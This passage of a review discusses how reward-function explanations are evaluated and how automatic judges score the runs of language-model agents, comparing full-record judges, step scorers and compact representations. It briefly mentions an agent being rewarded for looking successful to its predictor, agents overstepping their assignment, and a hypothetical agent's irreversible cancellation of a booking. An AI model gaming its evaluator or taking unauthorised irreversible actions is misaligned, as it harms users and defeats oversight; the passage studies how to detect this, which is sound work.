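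The summaries may also have lost more detail for some generators than for others, though this too is an inference. A one-step trajectory has only one position and one action, so its summary shows which action the agent took where. With seven steps, many different pairings of positions and actions can give the same counts. The Monte Carlo search produced trajectories of under three steps on average, so its pairs had less detail to lose than the random ones. However, these lengths come from the experiment with randomly drawn weights, and the trajectories used to train the networks may have been longer or shorter. The correlation on familiar pairs was at least 0.95 even for the random generator. Any difference between generators was therefore probably small for pairs of these lengths, though summaries of full 75-step runs could lose much more detail.

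None of the experiments isolates the effect of aggregation. The thesis varies the number of features in a linear model, but every version uses features of whole trajectories. The model's mean squared error was 0.469 with the best 10 features, 0.237 with 30 and 0.217 with all 46, so the last 16 features reduced the error only slightly.

A direct test would replace the summary network with one that scores each step from its full state and action, then averages the scores. This network could in principle reproduce the label exactly, because the label is the mean of the learned reward function's scores for single steps. Comparing the two networks' accuracy on the same pairs would indicate how much accuracy is lost by using the summary. Wanting to judge behaviour over several steps is not a strong reason against a step-level model, because the label depends only on the scores of individual steps.

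### Rating explanations by what a student learns

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) had already judged explanations by what a model learns from them. In their framework, a student learns to predict a teacher's decisions, and either can be a person or a model. The value of the teacher's explanations is how much they improve the student's accuracy. They compare the student to an applicant who studies past applications to a graduate school and the committee's decisions. If the committee also explained its decisions, the applicant should get better at predicting the next ones.

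The student sees explanations during training but not during the test, because an explanation can give away the answer. For example, a program could highlight the first word of every text it classifies as negative and the second word of every text it classifies as positive. A student that saw these highlights during the test would predict every decision correctly without understanding any of them.

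In one experiment, people marked the passages in film reviews that supported each review's verdict. With 600 training reviews, a student model's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 81.5% when training directed its attention to those passages. When the student instead had to predict the marked passages as a second task, its accuracy was 75.2%, slightly lower than without them. The measured value of the explanations depended on how the student used them, so the researchers tried several students. The resulting rankings of explanation methods agreed moderately to well.

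Pruthi and colleagues can attribute a gain to the explanations because they compare students that receive the same examples and answers, with and without explanations. Wehner and colleagues have no equivalent control, because the trajectories and rewards in their explanations are also the training data. Their results show which generator's pairs were most useful for training, but not whether a pair teaches more than two unrelated trajectories would. The network also receives both trajectories during the test, though not their rewards.

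*Learning to Scaffold* (2022) optimises the explanations themselves to improve the student's predictions. Wehner and colleagues do this on a small scale by choosing the criteria weights that work best for the network. They propose repeating this calibration for each user, but testing 30 sets of weights with 800 pairs each took 24,000 pairs, far more than a person could study.

Such numbers make artificial students appealing. Pruthi and colleagues point to an earlier study in which people learned from only 16 or 32 examples, too few to find significant differences between many of the explanation methods. They add that people's preconceptions may interfere with their predictions of what a model will do.

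But results from artificial students may not apply to people. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reports that the automatic evaluation by Pruthi and colleagues gave significantly different results from their own study with human subjects. It proposes giving the simulated learner the same information that a person would see. The network of Wehner and colleagues does not meet this standard, because it has exact counts for dozens of features but not the order of events. A person watching the grid would see the order and where each action took place, but would not have the exact counts.

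Automatic methods can also disagree with one another. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) scored explanations of a question-answering model in two ways, by training a student and by using a judge. The two sets of scores agreed best when the model wrote out its reasoning. Agreement was weak or negative when the explanations used a template to describe which parts of the input had mattered.

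### Tests with people

Wehner and colleagues did not test their explanations on people in a formal study, but the thesis reports that the researchers and a few informal testers noticed flaws in the learned reward function while looking at pairs. In some situations, the function gave no positive value to using the extinguisher, although the true reward was 1 per step. It also often gave a higher reward when the agent stood on a person's cell, even where this had no apparent benefit.

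The explanations are meant to reveal such flaws, but the network's correlation does not measure whether they do. A network could reproduce a flawed reward function perfectly without any sign that something was wrong, because it has no values of its own to compare the rewards with. A person could make that comparison but could not study 800 pairs, which would take more than 13 hours at one minute each. Wehner hopes that people would need fewer examples than a network.

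In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) found that researchers had no comprehensive way to assess whether people understand a reward function. Some earlier studies had asked participants how helpful they found an explanation, but their answers do not show whether they could predict a reward or spot a mistake.

The closest study with people is *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2024). Participants saw other trajectories that an agent could have taken from a given state, and their outcomes, and were tested on how well they understood the agent's preferences. The study also tested reward decomposition, which splits the expected reward for an action into meaningful parts. Combining the two methods significantly improved participants' performance. This supports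 showing people alternative trajectories, but the burning building example gives only a pair of average rewards, without the breakdown that was part of the successful combination.

Results from a small grid may not carry over to larger tasks. Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*, tested another method that uses trajectories to explain an agent's decisions in a grid world, an Atari game and a simulated running robot. In their human study, people seemed to find the explanations harder to interpret in the more complex environments.

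Wehner suggests a future study of counterfactual pairs in which one group gets the pairs and another gets twice as many single trajectories, a control that the experiments with networks lack. Participants could then predict rewards for new trajectories, or look for a flaw that the researchers had deliberately put into the reward function.

Two user studies from 2026 measure whether explanations help people teach a robot. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), participants demonstrate how a robot arm should move a mug while keeping it upright, close to the table and away from a laptop and people. The study compares explaining what the robot has not yet learned with giving no guidance and with showing the robot acting on its current reward function. The researchers then fit a new reward function to each participant's demonstrations, use it to select trajectories, and score those trajectories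 with the true reward. The study therefore measures how much an explanation improves the demonstrations that follow it, and a person's ability to predict rewards matters only to the extent that it improves their teaching.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses a similar measure for people who compare trajectories, with and without explanations of what the robot needs to learn. Participants see the trajectories in simulation because running arbitrary motions on a real robot would be unsafe. A safety filter would prevent accidents but also remove the unacceptable behaviour that people need to see and reject. Reward models calibrated on such filtered data score that behaviour too highly.

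## Models that judge the runs of language-model agents

A language-model agent writes messages, calls tools such as a search engine, a code interpreter or the buttons of a web page, and reads the replies. A run is the whole record of these messages, calls and replies. In the terms used so far, a run is a trajectory in which each message or call is an action and the state is everything the agent has read up to that point. Runs can take from two turns to more than a hundred and can fill hundreds of thousands of tokens.

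Designers usually treat one turn as one step. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They trained a search agent alongside a network that estimates, at every token, how well the run will end. In the median run, 89.5% of the variation in these estimates was between turns rather than within them.

For some tasks, a program can check the result, for instance by looking for the right order in a shop's database. But somebody has to write the check for each task, and it may reject valid solutions. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù and Kazemnejad (2025) had experts review 1,302 runs of web agents and found that the rule-based checks in common benchmarks tend to under-report success. People can judge almost any task, but they can't judge thousands of runs a day. An inexpensive automatic judge could choose the best of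 several runs, supply the reward for training, stop hopeless runs early, or score a benchmark that has no checker.

| Design | What it reads | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the full record | The task, the tools, and every message, call and reply | Nothing in principle, but often some screenshots or detail, to save space |
| Step scorer with an aggregation rule | The record up to each step | Once the scores are combined, which step was bad |
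| Compact learned representation | One vector for each action and each reply | Exact wording and, in the version described below, the order of steps |

### Reading the full record

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents Plan-RewardBench, a test with 1,171 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair attempt the same task with the same tools, and the judge picks the better one. The tasks involve refusing unsafe requests, noticing that no available tool can help, planning over many steps, and recovering from tool errors.

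Several language models attempted each task, and 70% of the runs are unaltered attempts. The researchers made the rest either by damaging runs, for example by dropping a budget limit, or by slightly editing the text of a good run without changing its tool calls or their results. Three language-model judges scored each run from 1 to 5, and the median became its score. When the judges disagreed widely, a further review either settled the score or discarded the run. A final check compared the two runs in each pair directly. Two people also judged 291 of the pairs. Their agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for refusals. These figures do not measure agreement with the benchmark's labels.

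The researchers matched runs roughly by length and by the share of text that came from tools, to stop judges from relying on length or format. On the hard planning tasks with a single request, the better runs average 4,340 tokens and the worse ones 4,355. The matching failed for unsafe requests, where the averages are 1,219 and 2,233, so a judge that picked the shorter run might do well on those 51 pairs.

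The table shows the accuracy of four judges, most of them models from 2025. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Average | Hard planning over several requests | Unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus, a general language model | 70.0% | 68.8% | 55.9% |
| Inf-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model that scores each run separately | 69.2% | 65.0% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5, a general language model | 68.5% | 45.8% | 84.8% |
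| RRM-32B, a reward model that reasons in writing | 66.5% | 62.1% | 60.3% |

The averages don't show how much accuracy varies between kinds of task. GPT-5 was the best of all judges on unsafe requests but worse than chance on the hardest planning tasks. A designer therefore needs accuracy figures for the kind of task the judge will assess.

Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than guessing. The drop was steepest for judges that read both runs at once. However, no single run in the benchmark reaches 30,000 tokens, so only inputs that combine two runs can exceed 32,000, and probably few do. The pattern is different when length is measured in turns. General language models picked the better run 60.2% of the time for runs of up to five turns, 71.8% for 16 to 20 turns and 65.8% for more than 30. For runs of more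 than 30 turns, the accuracy of reward models that score each run separately fell to 52.0%. Task type also changes with length, since most of the shortest runs come from the tasks where no tool helps.

Some of the mistakes resemble length bias. Judges often preferred an agent that made needless tool calls to one that answered directly, and they rewarded agents for retrying a failed call without changing anything. They also overlooked late violations when the earlier work was good. In one run, the user spends more than thirty messages on a hospital checklist and then asks for a script that switches off a badge check on the kiosks. The benchmark labels such runs by their worst unsafe episode, which amounts to taking a minimum over episodes, but many judges seemed to do something closer to averaging.

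A judge that is right 70% of the time can still be useful. Wang, Hu and colleagues had several judges choose among four runs by the same agent on a separate test of tool use. Choosing at random scored 49.3, and always choosing the best run would have scored 61.5. Choosing with Qwen-Plus scored 55.1, which achieved about 48% of the possible gain over random choice.

### Agreement with people

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 931 runs of agents that operate phone apps. Nine graduate students labelled the runs as successes or failures, with two to four students per run. The students agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing the disputed cases. The researchers combined six judging methods with five language models, and the judges' agreement with the final labels ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%.

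The best result came from a simple method that gives the judge a list of the agent's actions and at most 48 small screenshots, spread evenly over the run. With only the last screenshot, accuracy fell by about two to seven percentage points, depending on the language model. Adding screenshots helps only while they stay legible. With the same total number of pixels, 192 tiny screenshots scored three to four points lower than 48 larger ones. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the simple method used about 3,500 tokens per run, while a more elaborate method used 21,900 and was no more accurate.

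Precision, the share of accepted runs that succeeded, matters when designers train on the runs a judge accepts. *CUA-Universe* (2026) reports unusually high precision for a judge of computer-using agents. Three annotators rescored 960 runs in 16 applications without seeing the judge's scores. They found that 475 of the 480 runs the judge had accepted were full successes, a precision of 99.0%, and the other five were partial successes. They also found that 25 of the 480 rejected runs had succeeded.

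Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successful runs and 10% of failed ones. If half of all runs succeed, its precision is 90%. If only one in ten succeeds, the judge accepts nine successful runs and nine failed ones out of every hundred, and its precision falls to 50%. Precision measured on easy tasks can therefore be much higher than precision on hard ones.

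Wang, Gu and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy was strongly related to how well it ranked agents, but its precision was unrelated. High precision is not always necessary, because a judge that is too lenient to every agent may still put them in the right order. In the researchers' training experiments, more accurate judges also produced better agents.

The human labels contain errors too. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 of the runs that *AgentRewardBench* annotators had marked as successes and rejected eight. In one rejected run, the agent was supposed to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot. People and automatic verifiers agreed less about whether an agent had worked properly than about whether it had reached the goal.

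Giving a judge less to read can improve its verdicts. *EVIDENT* (2026) describes a system that extracts evidence from the screenshots before the judge sees the run. On the same runs, the same judge's agreement with people was 89–97% when it was given the extracted evidence and 58–72% when it was given raw screenshots. Agreement improved for both short and long runs.

### Scoring the steps of an agent

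Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, built DataPRM, a process reward model for agents that analyse data by writing code, running it and reading the output. They found that existing process reward models missed silent errors, where the code runs but the result is wrong. In one example, an agent reported drawing a 5.5-kilometre risk zone on a map, but the zone was missing from the saved image. The existing models also penalised useful exploration, such as guessing a column name, getting an error message and then looking up the right name.

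DataPRM is a four-billion-parameter language model that can run its own code to inspect the data before it scores a step. It gives 1 to a correct step, 0 to a mistake the run cannot recover from, and 0.5 to a mistake the agent can correct after seeing the error message. A larger language model supplied the training labels, which matched human experts' judgments in 86 of 100 spot checks.

The researchers name the sum and the mean as the usual ways to combine the scores. In training they use the mean:

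reward = ½ · outcome + ½ · (mean of the step scores)

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It replaces DataPRM's score for the last step if the two disagree.

Averaging the step scores can hide the distinction the three scores were meant to capture. Suppose one ten-step run has two mistakes that the agent corrects, and another has a single fatal one, with every other step scoring 1. Both have a mean of 0.9. The outcome separates them in training, where the first run earns 0.95 and the second earns 0.40 because its last step now counts as 0. But when a program picks among finished runs without knowing the right answer, the mean step score rates them equally. DataPRM can separate them only if it also gives low scores to the later steps that build on the fatal mistake, which it might do because it reads its own earlier verdicts.

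DataPRM selected a correct answer from 16 runs for 40.9% of the tasks in DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark. A majority vote among the answers scored 38.0%, and a maths reward model 18 times the size of DataPRM scored 29.1%, down from 31.3% with eight runs. On a second benchmark, DataPRM beat the majority vote by 25.6% to 23.1%, a difference of only two tasks out of 78. A version that could neither run code nor give a score of 0.5 reached 38.9% on DABStep, so those two features together added two percentage points. They also take more compute, since DataPRM used about 21,500 tokens per check, three times as many as a scorer without tools.

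A step scorer can need much less computation if it reuses what the agent's language model has already computed. In *TrajSelector*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a 0.6-billion-parameter scorer the language model's internal representation at the end of each step, and average the scores. They have no step labels, so they label every step of a solution right or wrong according to the solution's final answer, and let the scorer put doubtful steps in a third, neutral class. When choosing among 32 solutions, the scorer averaged 58.8% on six maths competitions, compared with 54.2% for a majority vote. The researchers tested it on written reasoning, not on runs with tools.

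If step scores serve as rewards, their total should not grow just because the run does. *ATTNSR* (2026) presents a method that guarantees this without a separate reward model. It divides a fixed budget among the intermediate steps according to how much attention the language model paid to them later in the run. The budget is

B = 0.25 · C · (R − R̄),

where R is the outcome, R̄ is a running average of outcomes, and C, between 0 and 1, measures how clear and consistent the attention pattern is. For a success with an average outcome of 0.6 and C = 0.5, the steps share 0.05 whether there are five of them or fifty. In a simulated household, success rose from 91.2% with rewards for the outcome alone to 97.1%. A control that assigned rewards by position reached 92.3%. The method did not clearly help on a shopping task, where it raised the success rate slightly but lowered the average score.

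### A compact representation of the run

In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) ask how much information about a run's outcome a short vector can preserve. Their model, Precog-RM, uses an existing text encoder, without changing it, to turn each action and each reply into a point in a common space, given by 3,072 numbers. The encoder places differently worded requests for the same thing close together. A small transformer then reduces each point to 128 numbers, taking the other points into account, and the model averages the results into a single vector for the run.

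To judge a new run, Precog-RM needs a few finished runs of the same task with known outcomes. It averages the vectors of the successes and those of the failures, and measures the distance from the new run to each average. The predicted probability of success is

P(success) = σ(d_fail − d_pass),

with the same function σ as in the Bradley–Terry formula. A run at distance 1 from the successes and 3 from the failures gets σ(2) ≈ 0.88.

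The researchers report that on tasks Precog-RM had not seen in training, its AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.95 across three benchmarks and three agents. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. The agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on each of these tasks.

Precog-RM receives no information about the order of steps. Adding this information lowered its AUROC from 0.906 to 0.814 in a test on customer-service tasks. Shuffling the steps then made almost no difference, so the network had not learned to use their order. But order mattered in one of the nine combinations of benchmark and agent, where a classifier that could read short sequences of steps scored 0.948 and Precog-RM scored 0.873.

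Predictions were worst for agents that interview a simulated patient and then give a diagnosis. To find out why, Gill and colleagues had the agents redo their diagnosis ten times from the same finished interview. Depending on the agent, between 17% and 34% of the interviews led to a real mixture of right and wrong diagnoses. No representation of the interview can predict such outcomes reliably, so they estimated the highest possible AUROC at 0.89 to 0.95.

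The representation transferred well to runs by agents absent from its training data, but not to new domains. On customer-service tasks, versions trained only on other domains scored between 0.76 and 0.82, while the same network with random weights scored 0.83.

Another version of Precog-RM judges unfinished runs and stops a run once the predicted probability of success or failure passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it stopped 45% of customer-service runs and 37% of function-calling runs early, saving 20% and 16% of all steps, respectively. Its predictions for the stopped runs were right 84% and 90% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 roughly doubled the savings but reduced accuracy to 74% and 77%. The model was therefore somewhat overconfident, since predictions made with at least 80% confidence should be right at least 80% of the time.

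The researchers then used it to save computation while training an eight-billion-parameter agent on customer-service tasks. They gave each stopped run its predicted outcome as the reward. The table shows the agent's success rate on test tasks, averaged over three training runs. Before training, this rate was 20.8%.

| Setting | Computing saved | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | – | 35.0% |
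| Threshold 0.8, a quarter of runs always finished | 10.1% | 35.6% |
| Threshold 0.8, earlier runs of each task available from the start | 47.3% | 31.9% |
| Threshold 0.7, earlier runs of each task available from the start | 63.0% | 28.3% |

The setting that saved 47.3% kept 78% of the improvement from training. Gill and colleagues stress that its result is within one standard deviation of ordinary training, but with three training runs per setting, this is weak evidence that early stopping did not hurt performance. If every run may stop early, the agent can also be rewarded for looking successful to the predictor, the usual danger of optimising a proxy. Making some runs finish gives the agent some true rewards for every task.

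### One irreversible mistake in sixty steps

Suppose a user asks a web agent to move a trip by a week. At step 12 of 60, the agent cancels a non-refundable hotel booking that it could have changed for free. It then books the same hotel again, so the user pays for it twice. The agent also moves the flights and the hire car, and it ends on a page that shows a correct itinerary.

| Design | Does it catch the mistake? |
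|---|---|
| Language model that sees the last screenshot | No |
| Language model that reads the full record and says whether the task succeeded | Perhaps |
| Language model that reads the full record and looks for harmful, irreversible actions | Probably, with some false alarms |
| Step scores with a sum or mean | Barely |
| Step scores with a minimum | Yes, if the scorer recognises the bad step |
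| Compact representation | Only if similar runs carry the label "failure" |

The last screenshot shows nothing wrong. The full record contains the cancellation, but a judge that checks only for success may still accept the itinerary. Asking about damage separately is better, as the reviewers for *AgentRewardBench* did with a question about side effects. The evidence for judges with such a narrow task is encouraging. In *ScopeBench* (2026), a judge checked whether agents had overstepped the limits of their assignment. In an audit of 100 long runs, it raised 50 alarms, which included all 36 violations that an expert found, so its precision was 72%.

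Suppose the step scorer gives each good step 0.95 and the cancellation 0.05. The mean falls only from 0.95 to 0.935, because the bad step is averaged with 59 good ones. The sum falls from 57 to 56.1, and one additional good step would more than make up for the loss. The minimum falls to 0.05, but a minimum over 60 steps is sensitive to scorer errors. If each good step has a 1% chance of wrongly getting a very low score, 45% of faultless runs will contain at least one such score. Taking the minimum only over steps that pay, cancel, delete or send something reduces this share, to about 5% if there are five such steps.

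The scorer also has to detect that the cancellation was a mistake. A click on "cancel" is a valid action, and the page may confirm it without showing the lost money. A scorer that can look up the booking terms, as DataPRM can inspect data files, is more likely to catch the mistake, provided that its checks change nothing on the site.

Precog-RM would average 120 vectors for this run, and two of them are for the cancellation and its reply. Its transformer could spread the information to other steps, but it would learn to do so only from runs labelled as failures because of similar cancellations. If the labels come from a check of the final itinerary, this run counts as a success. The mistake is easier to detect directly after step 12, when it makes up two of 24 vectors instead of two of 120, so a designer who uses such a model should record its prediction after every step.

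For finished runs, the best choice here is a language model that reads the full record and looks specifically for irreversible actions, with a person checking what it flags. The model is not reliable for naming the exact step. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), four judges all named the same step in only three of 57 runs, although at least two of them came within one step of each other in 56.

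These designs all score a step after it has happened, so none of them would save the user's money. To prevent the loss, a judge would have to review the cancellation before the agent carries it out.
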